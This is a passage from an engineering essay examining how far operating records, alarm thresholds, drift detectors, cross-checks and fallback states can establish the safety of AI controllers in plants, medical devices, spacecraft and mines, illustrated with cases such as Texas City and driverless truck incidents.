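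The method is also fragile, because a single failure proves that the system has faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if no failures have been observed, the worst-case probability of future operation without failure never falls below the probability that the software has no faults, however long the period. After any failure, this worst-case probability falls towards zero as the period gets longer.

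*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who also allows for the possibility that one run affects another. It finds that when the other evidence is weak, more successful runs can eventually lower the confidence she may claim, because she can read a long string of successes as a sign that the system is nearly, but not quite, good enough.

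The 95% has to rest on evidence other than the record. For a conventional controller or a guard, that evidence can come from reading the design, checking the code and proving its properties. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so by their account the tenfold gain is available for the equipment around the AI but not for the AI itself. Someone who has proved useful properties of a small network might disagree, but only because she has evidence about the network. An owner who relies on monitoring alone has no such evidence, and so no basis for the 95%.

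### Extending trust a year at a time

Even with a tenfold gain, no test before service could cover the lifetime of a whole fleet. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a successful type of airliner may make 100 million to a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

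The steps grow quickly. If the owner of a column began with 95% confidence in its controller, 840 failure-free hours would support about 8,400 more, almost a year. The total of 9,240 would then support another ten and a half years. After that, the record would support more time than any column is likely to run. In the first step, the worst-case chance of a dangerous failure is about 4%, which may be tolerable on a column with a good trip but would be unacceptable on a ventilator.

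Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, criticises bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. He also objects that it exposes early adopters to more risk than later ones. A failure rate low enough for ten test vehicles in their first year may be too high for 10,000 vehicles in their fifth, and the people near the first ten bear the higher risk.

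Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at the start but consider this ethically sound, because the risk is always low enough to be tolerable. Good experience then lowers the estimate further. They compare this with the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

This answers the objection about early adopters if the risk on the first day is tolerable. The design evidence has to establish that, because on the first day there is no record. An owner who has only telemetry can find out whether the system was safe enough for the first workers or patients only by exposing them to it. That owner would also have to extend trust in much shorter steps. To be 95% sure that the next period will pass without a failure, the owner could extend trust by only one nineteenth of the hours already served.

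Monitoring also makes aviation safer, because airlines report and investigate incidents promptly and regulators order repairs before the same fault can cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if it keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This is a good reason to monitor every AI controller, but improvement over time does not show that a system was safe to begin with. Bishop also accepts, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, that testing in advance cannot show that the unsafe failure rate is low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics.

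### What an update does to the hours already collected

A repair changes the system, so the owner's existing record is of the system before the change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fault could make the system. They think the only way to become confident that this has not happened is to run the software for a long time again. They add that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

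Retraining is a bigger change than most repairs because it in effect produces a new controller. On the strict view, the count of failure-free hours returns to zero. An AI retrained every month never has more than about 720 hours behind it, so the bound on its failure rate never falls below one failure in 240 hours, even if it has run the plant for ten years. A controller that learns continuously never accumulates a record of this kind, because it is always changing.

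Frequent updates also reduce the advantage of a fleet. The maker of 3,400 pumps could show the weakest SIL 3 rate in a year, but if it changes the software every three months, it needs 13,600 pumps to show the same rate for each version.

Discarding every old hour seems wasteful, especially when the change is small. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise treating old evidence as either fully valid or worthless, and use conservative Bayesian inference to give it partial credit. In their example, a self-driving vehicle has operated through the winter without a failure and is about to operate in summer. Weather and traffic data indicate that hard conditions make up 9% of summer driving, compared with 14% in winter, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. She is also 80% confident in advance that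 the vehicle fails in no more than one in 10,000 driving scenarios.

With these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it leaves open the possibility that summer is worse.

Old evidence therefore keeps about an eighth of its value in a favourable case, where the software has not changed and the assessor has data about the difference. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave extending this framework to software updates for future work. For a retrained network, an engineer would need some reason to be 90% confident that the new weights are no worse than the old. She could get one by replaying past data through both versions or repeating a proof on the new weights, but not from the old version's telemetry alone.

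### Failure rates within reach

One site can collect about 30,000 operating hours in three or four years. If those hours are free of failures, the controller stays unchanged and the conditions of the rule hold, they put an upper bound of about one in 10,000 hours on the dangerous failure rate. That is ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows. A few dozen identical sites can collect enough failure-free hours in a year to support a SIL 1 rate, and a maker of thousands of identical devices can collect enough to support SIL 3, provided that it doesn't change the software and the devices face similar conditions. For a single column, a single mine or a ventilator design made in small numbers, an operating record cannot establish the failure rates that engineers require when nothing else would prevent a death if the controller failed.

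These limits depend on how much evidence an owner can collect, so they vary. Littlewood and Strigini had argued that each kind of evidence can demonstrate reliability only up to some level, and that designers should plan for this. In their 2011 article, they complain that people cite them for a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of one in 10,000, when they had proposed none.

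Engineers can use the record just to show how often the AI calls on a trip, and get evidence about the trip itself from other sources. To support a claim that the trip fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they can examine its design and run about 3,000 test demands on a bench without a failure. The bench tests may take only weeks.

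## What telemetry and thresholds miss

A failure-free record means only that nobody noticed a failure. People can miss one if engineers set the alarm limits wrong or the sensors are inaccurate, even in a plant that records everything.

### How engineers set a threshold

Some thresholds come from what the equipment can withstand, like the pressure vessel's trip at 2.6 bar. That limit doesn't detect smaller changes. If the pressure has averaged 2.0 bar for a year and now averages 2.1, something has probably changed, and an engineer would like to know long before the trip acts.

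For this, engineers use a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. They collect readings while the process runs normally, then calculate the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings scatter. They usually set the limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the vessel's readings have a mean of 2.0 bar and a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, the limits are 1.85 and 2.15 bar, and any reading outside them raises an alarm.

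Even a healthy process crosses these limits now and then. In university notes on quality control, Maghsoodloo puts the rate at about 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, provided that the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). That is one in about 370. When the mean shifts, more of the curve lies beyond a limit and the alarm comes sooner. If the vessel's mean rises by one standard deviation, to 2.05 bar, about 2.28% of readings cross a limit:

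average wait = 1 / (chance that one reading crosses a limit) = 1 / 0.0228 ≈ 44 samples

*Shewhart ARL*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, gives the same figure and says the chart is slow to detect a shift this small. The table applies the formula to a plant that takes one reading a minute and adds a second set of limits for comparison.

| Change in the mean | Average wait, limits at 3 standard deviations | Average wait, limits at 4 standard deviations |
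|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 minutes, or about 6 hours | 15,800 minutes, or about 11 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 minutes | 12 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

These are averages, and detection can take much longer. With the usual limits, about one in ten shifts of one standard deviation goes unnoticed for 100 minutes or more.

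Engineers can detect a small shift sooner by charting a weighted average of recent readings instead of each reading by itself. The shift pushes every reading the same way, so it builds up in the average while random scatter mostly cancels out. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, this chart can raise the alarm after about five samples, compared with about 15 for the ordinary chart, at roughly the same false alarm rate.

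All these figures assume that readings are independent, but readings taken a minute apart are not, just as hours of operation are not. Alarms therefore cluster, and the real false-alarm rate may be far from one in 370.

A good controller can also keep a fault from showing on the pressure chart. Suppose deposits are slowly blocking the vessel's outlet pipe. The controller opens the outlet valve a little further each week, and the pressure stays at 2.0 bar until the valve is fully open. A chart of the valve's position would show the problem much earlier. But if the controller is a neural network, an engineer who sees an unusual valve position may not know whether the controller is compensating for a fault or has found a better way to run the process.

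### A hundred channels at once

One false alarm every six hours is tolerable. But a plant with 100 channels, each with its own chart, gets one about every four minutes, or about 390 a day. If a real shift happens once a week, operators receive about 2,700 false alarms for each real one. HSE assumed that an operator fails about once in 10 demands in a well-designed system, and nobody could expect operators to do that well here.

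Widening the limits to four standard deviations cuts the false alarms to about nine a day, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes 12 hours to notice on average, instead of 44 minutes. A better chart can shorten the delay for the same number of false alarms, but any chart will still detect shifts more slowly when its limits are set to give fewer false alarms.

The usual remedy is alarm management, in which engineers review each alarm and remove those that require no action from the operator. They also group alarms that a single fault sets off, and set different limits for start-up and steady running. This can make a control room usable again, but only if engineers know beforehand which alarms matter. They know this for pumps and valves, but they know much less about how a learned controller might go wrong, so they may remove the alarm that would have given the first sign of trouble.

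### Drift and unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller can get worse even if its weights never change, because the process around it changes. Naveed and colleagues distinguish two causes. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, such as when a column's controller, trained on mild winters, runs in a severe one. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right output changes. If a heat exchanger gets dirty, for example, the same valve opening delivers less heat, so an opening that used to be correct no longer is.

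Data drift is fairly easy to look for. An engineer compares the last week's readings with the training data and sets a limit on how much they may differ. Concept drift is harder to detect because it can happen while every input stays within its usual range. In a plant, though, the owner can look for it by comparing the measured effect of each valve movement with the effect that a model of the process predicts.

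Other detectors judge one input at a time and flag it if it is unlike the training data, or "out-of-distribution". The simplest detector gives each reading its own permitted range, so it misses unusual combinations. For example, it would accept a normal summer feed rate alongside a normal winter air temperature, even if the two never occurred together in training. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby write that whole systems often fail because components that each meet their own requirements interact in ways nobody foresaw. Limits on individual components may miss these failures.

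Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for such detectors in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*. Testers cannot invent every input that a network will meet, but a detector in service only has to judge the inputs that arrive. It is also easier to test than the network, because it gives a yes-or-no answer and engineers can check whether it reacts to altered data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that nobody yet fully understands where such detectors work. A detector that recognises artificially darkened images in a test may still miss other changes.

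### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors predict a network's errors. Their network finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft and draws a box around it. It was wrong on about one in five of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen before, under a strict rule for how closely the box had to fit.

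They tried three monitors, separately and together:

- **Operating conditions:** a fixed rule checks from navigation data that the aircraft is within the permitted approach, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway.
- **Image properties:** a detector measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and the amount of information in the image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training data.
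- **Internal signals:** a detector looks at the signals in the network's last layer and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct results in training.

The percentages below follow from the rates that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitors in use | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Wrong results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 20% |
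| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 18% |

The first two monitors were hardly more likely to reject a wrong result than a correct one, so they did little better than rejecting images at random. The third was clearly better, though it still missed four errors in five. With all three running, the aircraft lost two-fifths of its correct results, and about 18% of the results that passed were wrong.

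The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to reject images from places where the system wasn't designed to work, even when the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple methods to illustrate the categories, and they emphasise that the three monitors mostly catch different errors. But they agree that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical systems.

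They then tested the two detectors on drift by adding fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the same images. In heavy fog, the image detector rejected 96% of the wrong results, but also 94% of the correct ones. With slight noise, it rejected nearly every image, including all the wrong results. A moderate blur, like a view through frosted glass, almost doubled the network's error rate to 39%. The detector rejected only 16% of those errors, but 22% of the correct results. The detector that reads internal signals did worse on most of the altered images, perhaps because the alterations disturbed those signals too.

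Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions. An aircraft can usually break off a landing and try again, but in a mine, the same detector would keep driverless trucks parked throughout a week of fog.

Unfamiliar inputs are much easier to detect when a controller uses six readings than when it uses a camera. But an AI can handle some unfamiliar inputs well. Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi reportedly kept working after engineers modified the plant, and a strict detector might well have taken it out of service.

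### Thresholds tied to safety claims

The thresholds discussed so far apply to readings, inputs or the quality of outputs. Safety performance indicators, such as the count of one-metre violations by self-driving cars, are used to check safety claims instead. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety researchers Johansson and Koopman define these indicators as metrics, supported by data, that set a threshold for whether a safety claim is valid. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for them.

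On a distillation column, an output threshold might sound an alarm when the product is impure. To set up an indicator, an engineer would instead start from a claim such as "the AI causes at most one demand a year on the trip" and work out how many demands would discredit it. If demands arrive at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of four or more in the same year is about 2%. Four demands in a year should make the owner doubt the claim and reopen the safety argument, even if every tonne of product was pure.

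Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish leading indicators, which warn of possible trouble, from lagging indicators, which measure past performance. For example, the number of times conditions call for an automatic safety shutdown, or trip, is a leading indicator of accidents. Some assurance cases use these indicators to adjust the stated confidence in a system while it operates.

An owner may want separate indicators for start-up and steady running, or for rain and dry weather, but cannot always tell which situation applied. The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues divides the evidence between the possible situations according to how likely each one is. If a car's sensor data indicate an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

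Indicators improve on output thresholds because each one has a stated connection to safety. But no indicator covers a hazard that nobody wrote a claim about, and a faulty sensor can cause errors in an indicator just as it can in a guard.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in and let none out. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a monitored process can go wrong while its main reading seems to improve.

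The tower was 52 metres tall. Its level transmitter, the instrument that sent the liquid level to the control room, covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, and its calibration was wrong. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US Chemical Safety Board, compares the readings with the true levels:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | True level |
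|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The explosion happened at 13:20. The operator at the control board had believed the falling level reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. A separate switch should have sounded an alarm at 2.4 metres but failed, and the silence reassured him. He could not easily have recognised the failure because nobody had told the operators the switch's setting.

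The ordinary high-level alarm did work. It sounded at 3:09 that morning, when the reading passed 72%, and every later reading in the table is also above that limit. But operators often filled the tower above the transmitter's range on purpose, because too low a level could damage the furnace. Over the last 19 start-ups, the level had crossed the alarm limit 65 times, and the tower had run for more than 50 hours with the alarm active. The level really was high each time, so these weren't false alarms in the statistical sense, but operators no longer treated the alarm as a reason to act.

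A basic automatic controller might have prevented this accident. The start-up procedure called for the outlet valve to run in automatic mode with a target level of 50%, but the operators had it in manual. Even the false readings were far above 50%, so the controller would probably have opened the valve. However, anyone who judged the process by the trend in those readings would have concluded that it was getting safer all morning.

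The company's computers had also recorded years of warning signs. The level rose above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups, and both level and pressure stayed within their limits in only one. Since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had twice risen high enough that it probably opened the relief valves. CSB found that managers had access to these records but did not review them effectively, and that nobody investigated the earlier start-ups. The refinery's management relied instead on its low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor measure of explosion risk. A safety performance indicator for the claim "the level stays within the transmitter's range" would have failed at most of the start-ups and required no new telemetry.

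### Falsely low glucose readings

A false reading can do more harm when many people rely on the same product. People with diabetes wear FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors to track their glucose continuously. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), a letter to pharmacies dated 24 November, warned that certain of these sensors gave incorrect low readings. Abbott (2025) told customers that someone who trusts a low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin, for a long time.

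The faulty sensors came from one of several production lines. Abbott estimated that about 3 million sensors from that line were in the United States, and that about half of those were already used or expired. It had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault, of which 57 events and none of the deaths were in the United States. The FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, put the recall in its most serious class. Its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* put the count at 860 serious injuries by 7 January 2026, with deaths still at seven. These reports do not prove that the sensor caused each injury.

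Some patients connect these sensors to an insulin delivery device. The FDA's notice gives no separate count of harm among them, so it doesn't establish whether automated dosing made the fault more or less dangerous. Suppose an automated pump is set to maintain a glucose reading of 110 milligrams per decilitre, and the sensor reads 70 too low. The pump withholds insulin until the reading reaches 110, when the patient's true level is 180. If the pump controls the reading well, the telemetry shows a steady 110, just as it would with an accurate sensor.

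A glucose reading that is too high can also be dangerous, because the patient may take too much insulin and develop severe low blood sugar. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) describes an earlier recall of some Libre 3 sensors whose inaccurate readings carried this risk. There were two reported injuries and no deaths.

The FDA repeats Abbott's advice to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match a patient's symptoms or expectations. This is sensible, but it depends on the patient noticing a mismatch, and at Texas City the false reading matched what the operator expected.

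### Second sensors and mass balances

The obvious protection against a faulty sensor is to add more sensors. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but an operator can't tell which. With three, a computer can take the middle value and ignore one bad reading. This fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way, because the middle value is then wrong too. Two glucose sensors from the same faulty production line could easily fail this way.

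Engineers therefore prefer diverse sensors, which measure the same thing by different methods. A level transmitter might work by buoyancy and its partner by radar. Diverse sensors can still fail together for other reasons, such as a shared maintenance schedule. At Texas City, the level transmitter and the separate high-level switch failed on the same morning. Operators had reported before the start-up that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors decided that there was no time to repair it. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped the technicians who were checking the alarms, also for lack of time.

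A mass balance needs no second level sensor. It uses the fact that liquid which flows in and does not flow out must still be in the tower:

change in volume = (flow in − flow out) × time

Each metre of height in the Texas City tower held about 11 cubic metres. If the feed had been, say, 2 cubic metres a minute with nothing leaving, the level would have risen by about 18 centimetres a minute, or 32 metres in three hours. A computer could have compared this expected rise with the falling level reading and raised an alarm within half an hour. The refinery measured the flow in and out, but the CSB found that the control display did not make the imbalance clear enough, and that the start-up procedure contained no instruction to calculate the balance and no explanation of how to do it.

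Mass balances work well for detecting large errors over a few hours, but small meter errors add up over longer periods. If the meter on a flow of 2 cubic metres a minute reads 1% too high, the error in the calculated volume grows by about 29 cubic metres a day, which is more than 2.5 metres of level in a tower that size. That error could mask a slow leak of 20 cubic metres a day. The method is also much harder to use on a patient, because no flow meter measures meals or exercise.

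Cross-checks like these are probably the most useful thing an owner can add to telemetry, because they can expose a false reading without anyone having to understand the AI. They have to be in place before a fault occurs, and an engineer has to decide how much disagreement should raise an alarm. If that limit is too low, the cross-checks will add false alarms to a control room that may already have hundreds a day.

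## Whether there is time to act and a safe state to go to

Even if the sensors are accurate, the cross-checks work, and an alarm correctly reports that the AI has made a dangerous mistake, a person or a device still has to bring the process to a safe state before the mistake does harm. Stopping is usually safe for a mine truck, but not for a ventilator or the equipment that cleans the air in a spacecraft.

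### Process safety time

Engineers call the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes, if nobody acts, the process safety time. A response is fast enough only if

detection + decision + switchover + recovery < process safety time

A monitor takes time to detect a fault. A guard or a person then decides what to do and hands control to a backup, which needs time to stop the process from getting worse.

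Suppose the pressure vessel, which normally runs at 2.0 bar, bursts at 2.8 bar. If the AI closes the outlet valve by mistake and the pressure rises by 0.05 bar per second, the process safety time is 16 seconds. The pressure reaches the guard's limit of 2.3 bar after six seconds, and a guard that checks every two seconds detects this by the eighth second. If it switches to the backup at once and the backup takes three seconds to stop the rise, the whole response takes at most 11 seconds from when the valve closes. An operator who needs half a minute to read the alarm and find the right valve would be too late.

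The engineer has to use the longest plausible time for each step, because a response that averages ten seconds can take 20.

A monitor that reacts in time still needs a safe state to put the system in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI that controls robots and other machines, finds that no single response is safe in every situation. A robot that stops while balancing or carrying a load may cause the accident that stopping was meant to prevent. The survey also notes that monitoring gives people little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in.

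### Carbon dioxide in a spacecraft cabin

In a sealed cabin, equipment has to remove the carbon dioxide that the crew breathes out. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), a technical brief, puts one person's output at 1.04 kilograms a day with exercise and 0.91 without. If removal stops in a cabin of 100 cubic metres with four people on board, each producing about a kilogram a day, the gas builds up as follows:

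4 kg a day ≈ 167 g an hour ≈ 3.8 moles an hour

pressure rise = 3.8 × 8.31 × 295 / 100 ≈ 93 pascals an hour ≈ 0.7 mmHg an hour

Here 8.31 is the gas constant and 295 is the cabin temperature in kelvin, about 22°C. For comparison, ordinary air pressure at sea level is 760 mmHg. The table is for a cabin that starts at 2 mmHg of carbon dioxide.

| Carbon dioxide level | Significance, according to NASA | Time after removal stops |
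|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg | Current limit, as an average over one hour | 1.4 hours |
| 4.5 mmHg | Crews have reported fatigue, poor sleep and nausea above this level | 3.6 hours |
| 7.5 mmHg | Top of the range that earlier requirements accepted | 8 hours |
| 14.9 mmHg | Level reached on Apollo 13 | 18 hours |

The symptoms come from anecdotal reports. NASA also cites several studies on Earth in which carbon dioxide at the levels usual in spacecraft did not impair people's thinking. A crew could therefore probably still make repairs for several hours. A control chart that takes 44 minutes on average to detect a small shift might be good enough here, though it would be useless on the pressure vessel.

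The crew can gain some time by resting. By NASA's figures, a person exercising hard produces about seven times as much carbon dioxide as one who is awake but not exercising. Four sleeping people would raise the level by less than 0.5 mmHg an hour. But this calculation assumes the cabin air is well mixed, and NASA mentions local build-ups that fixed sensors do not measure. If the same fault also stopped the fans, a sleeping astronaut might be breathing much worse air than the sensor indicated.

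The safe state is another working system for removing carbon dioxide, because switching off the AI would not stop the crew from producing it. The International Space Station has an American system and a Russian one, with canisters of lithium hydroxide as a backup. NASA describes the canisters as simple and highly reliable, but each can be used only once. Removing a kilogram of carbon dioxide takes at least 1.09 kilograms of lithium hydroxide, so a crew of four would use about 4.4 kilograms a day. A store of 100 kilograms would last at most 23 days. That is long enough to leave an orbiting station, but a crew on its way to Mars would have to repair the main system before the canisters ran out.

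In 1970, the Apollo 13 crew ran short of canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air. After an oxygen tank exploded, three astronauts had to live for four days in a lunar module supplied for two people for two days. The main spacecraft had spare canisters, but they were the wrong shape for the lunar module. People on the ground worked out how to connect them using plastic bags, tape and a suit hose, and the carbon dioxide level fell from 14.9 to 1 mmHg.

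That kind of help depends on conversation. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach Earth from the Moon, but about 3 to 22 minutes from Mars. One question and its answer could take 44 minutes, during which the carbon dioxide would rise by only about 0.5 mmHg. But a repair that needed 20 exchanges in sequence could take nearly 15 hours, and the level would rise by about 10 mmHg. People on Earth could supervise the air system on a Mars flight, but the crew would need a backup that it could start without asking Earth.

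In a spacesuit there is hardly any time to act. If the suit contains 50 litres of free gas, a wearer who is awake but not working hard raises the carbon dioxide level by about 6 mmHg a minute, and it passes the cabin limit in half a minute. NASA's suits have a purge valve for emergencies, but opening it can upset the balance of oxygen and carbon dioxide.

People in a sealed space may also lose the ability to rescue themselves, so a crew cannot serve as the backup for its air supply if it notices a problem too late to act. The web edition of NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* describes how the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 23 landed on a freezing lake in 1976. The crew had to close the ventilation to keep water out. The cosmonauts were alive when a helicopter dragged the capsule to the shore, but carbon dioxide had incapacitated them.

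### Ventilators and insulin pumps

A patient who cannot breathe unaided has much less time than an astronaut in a cabin. An adult's lungs hold very roughly 2.5 litres of gas, and the body uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute. If the patient has been breathing ordinary air, the lungs contain about 0.35 litres of oxygen, which lasts less than a minute and a half. The blood holds more, but its oxygen level becomes dangerously low well before the supply runs out, so a nurse at the other end of the ward may not arrive in time. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand might extend the time to eight or nine minutes in healthy lungs, but diseased lungs often hold less gas.

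In closed-loop ventilation, a controller sets the size and rate of the breaths and the amount of oxygen, using measurements such as blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. If the controller fails, the rest of the ventilator can keep delivering breaths at settings a doctor chose earlier. This fallback takes effect within one breath, but it is safe only for a while, because a patient whose lungs get worse may soon need different settings. If the pump itself fails, someone has to squeeze a bag by hand, whatever kind of controller is used.

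Automated insulin delivery is slower, but its mistakes are hard to reverse. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the pump normally gives one unit an hour. If it wrongly gives three extra units while her glucose is 130, that is enough insulin to lower it by 150. The pump can stop, but it cannot remove insulin already under the skin. Withholding the normal dose takes three hours to offset the extra units, and much of the extra insulin will have acted by then. She needs sugar, and if she is asleep, somebody has to wake her to give it.

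Stopping insulin delivery is not safe for long either. Pumps generally use fast-acting insulin, so a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets none for several hours may develop ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The usual fallback is therefore a fixed background dose set in advance. This works when the controller has crashed or lost contact with its sensor. But if the sensor sends plausible but false readings, as some glucose sensors have, the pump detects no fault and does not switch to the fallback automatically.

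For insulin, the better protection is to limit each dose before the pump delivers it. But three units may be the right dose after a meal and dangerous at bedtime, so a limit low enough for bedtime may stop the controller from giving enough insulin for dinner.

Most closed-loop ventilators and insulin pumps in ordinary use follow formulas, patient models and rules that engineers wrote, though some adjust themselves to the individual. Their success shows that a machine can do these jobs, but it is weaker evidence about controllers that learned their behaviour from data.

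Randomised trials are good at showing whether automatic control keeps patients' glucose or oxygen in range for more of the day, but they rarely trigger the fallback often enough to test it well. If a trial gave an automated pump to 200 people for six months and nobody came to serious harm, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on risk at about one serious event per 33 patient-years. The fallback might have started many times or hardly at all, and the average glucose figures would not show which. Engineers can test it much faster by deliberately disconnecting the sensor on a bench.

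### Driverless haul trucks

Mines are the easiest of these cases, because a stopped truck usually harms nobody. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, count 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. They consider the risk of collision much lower with these trucks than with human drivers. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks.

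They also reviewed 53 short accounts of incidents with driverless trucks that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver strayed into the truck's path and the truck braked, but in seven of those the vehicles still collided. Detecting a vehicle and braking is therefore sometimes too late to prevent a collision. The accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because many successful stops probably never reached the regulator.

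One of the seven collisions happened on a night shift in August 2014. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the regulator WorkSafe WA, a control room operator had told a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The turn existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart, which sprays the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

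Monitoring would probably have given no warning. The truck was following its assigned route, so comparing its position with that route would have shown nothing unusual until the cart appeared. The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but WorkSafe WA found that the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck would go. It blamed the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads.

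The truck's speed sets its process safety time. At 40 km/h, a truck covers about 11 metres per second. If it takes one second to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 36 metres to stop. On a wet road where it can slow by only one metre per second every second, it needs about 73 metres. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the truck stops in time in the first case and hits it in the second, though it sends the same command to its brakes in both.

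Ten of the 53 accounts describe trucks losing their grip on wet roads. In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide. It had slowed to 9 km/h and was still in its lane when it crossed the edge of its planned path and braked hard. It then slid into the bank of earth beside the road. The event took nine seconds. An engineering analysis found that the truck had worked as designed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking was the best response to a slide. In another case, a truck slid, turned sideways and rolled over.

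Rain also caused a collision at Jimblebar in March 2019. According to a statement from the regulator in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an empty truck moving at about 14 km/h slid into the path of a loaded one moving at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. BHP had a procedure for restricting speed in bad weather but had not applied it because the rain came suddenly. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated.

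The response at Jimblebar depended on a person learning about the rain in time. Control room staff cannot see the state of the roads, so they rely on people in the pit to report it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that companies increasingly move control rooms to distant cities. A system that used a rain gauge or measured wheel slip could slow every truck automatically, which would remove the slowest step in the response.

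This supports the conclusion of Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) that automation changed one mine's risks but did not eliminate them. The most frequent hazard shifted from the driver's awareness to the condition of the road when driverless trucks replaced human drivers. None of this makes driverless trucks worse than the trucks they replaced.

### Stopped trucks that moved again

In December 2019, two workers at a mine in Western Australia walked up to two stopped driverless trucks, and the trucks drove off. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mine safety regulator at the time, describes the incident.

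Two self-driving trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and the mine sent two workers to drive them away by hand. The trucks were still connected to the network, but everyone believed that they had lost contact and could not move by themselves. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system kept a protective zone around those vehicles. As staff deactivated those vehicles one by one, the zones disappeared. When the last zone disappeared, the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their previous orders. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear.

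The trucks were in "exception" mode, a pause that ends by itself once its cause is gone. They should have been suspended before anyone approached. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers did not check them. DMIRS told mines to define which stopped states are safe to approach and to make those states recognisable in the field.

A truck is in a safe state only if it is stopped and will stay stopped until a person deliberately releases it. A speed chart can't confirm this, because it shows zero for both a paused truck and a suspended one.

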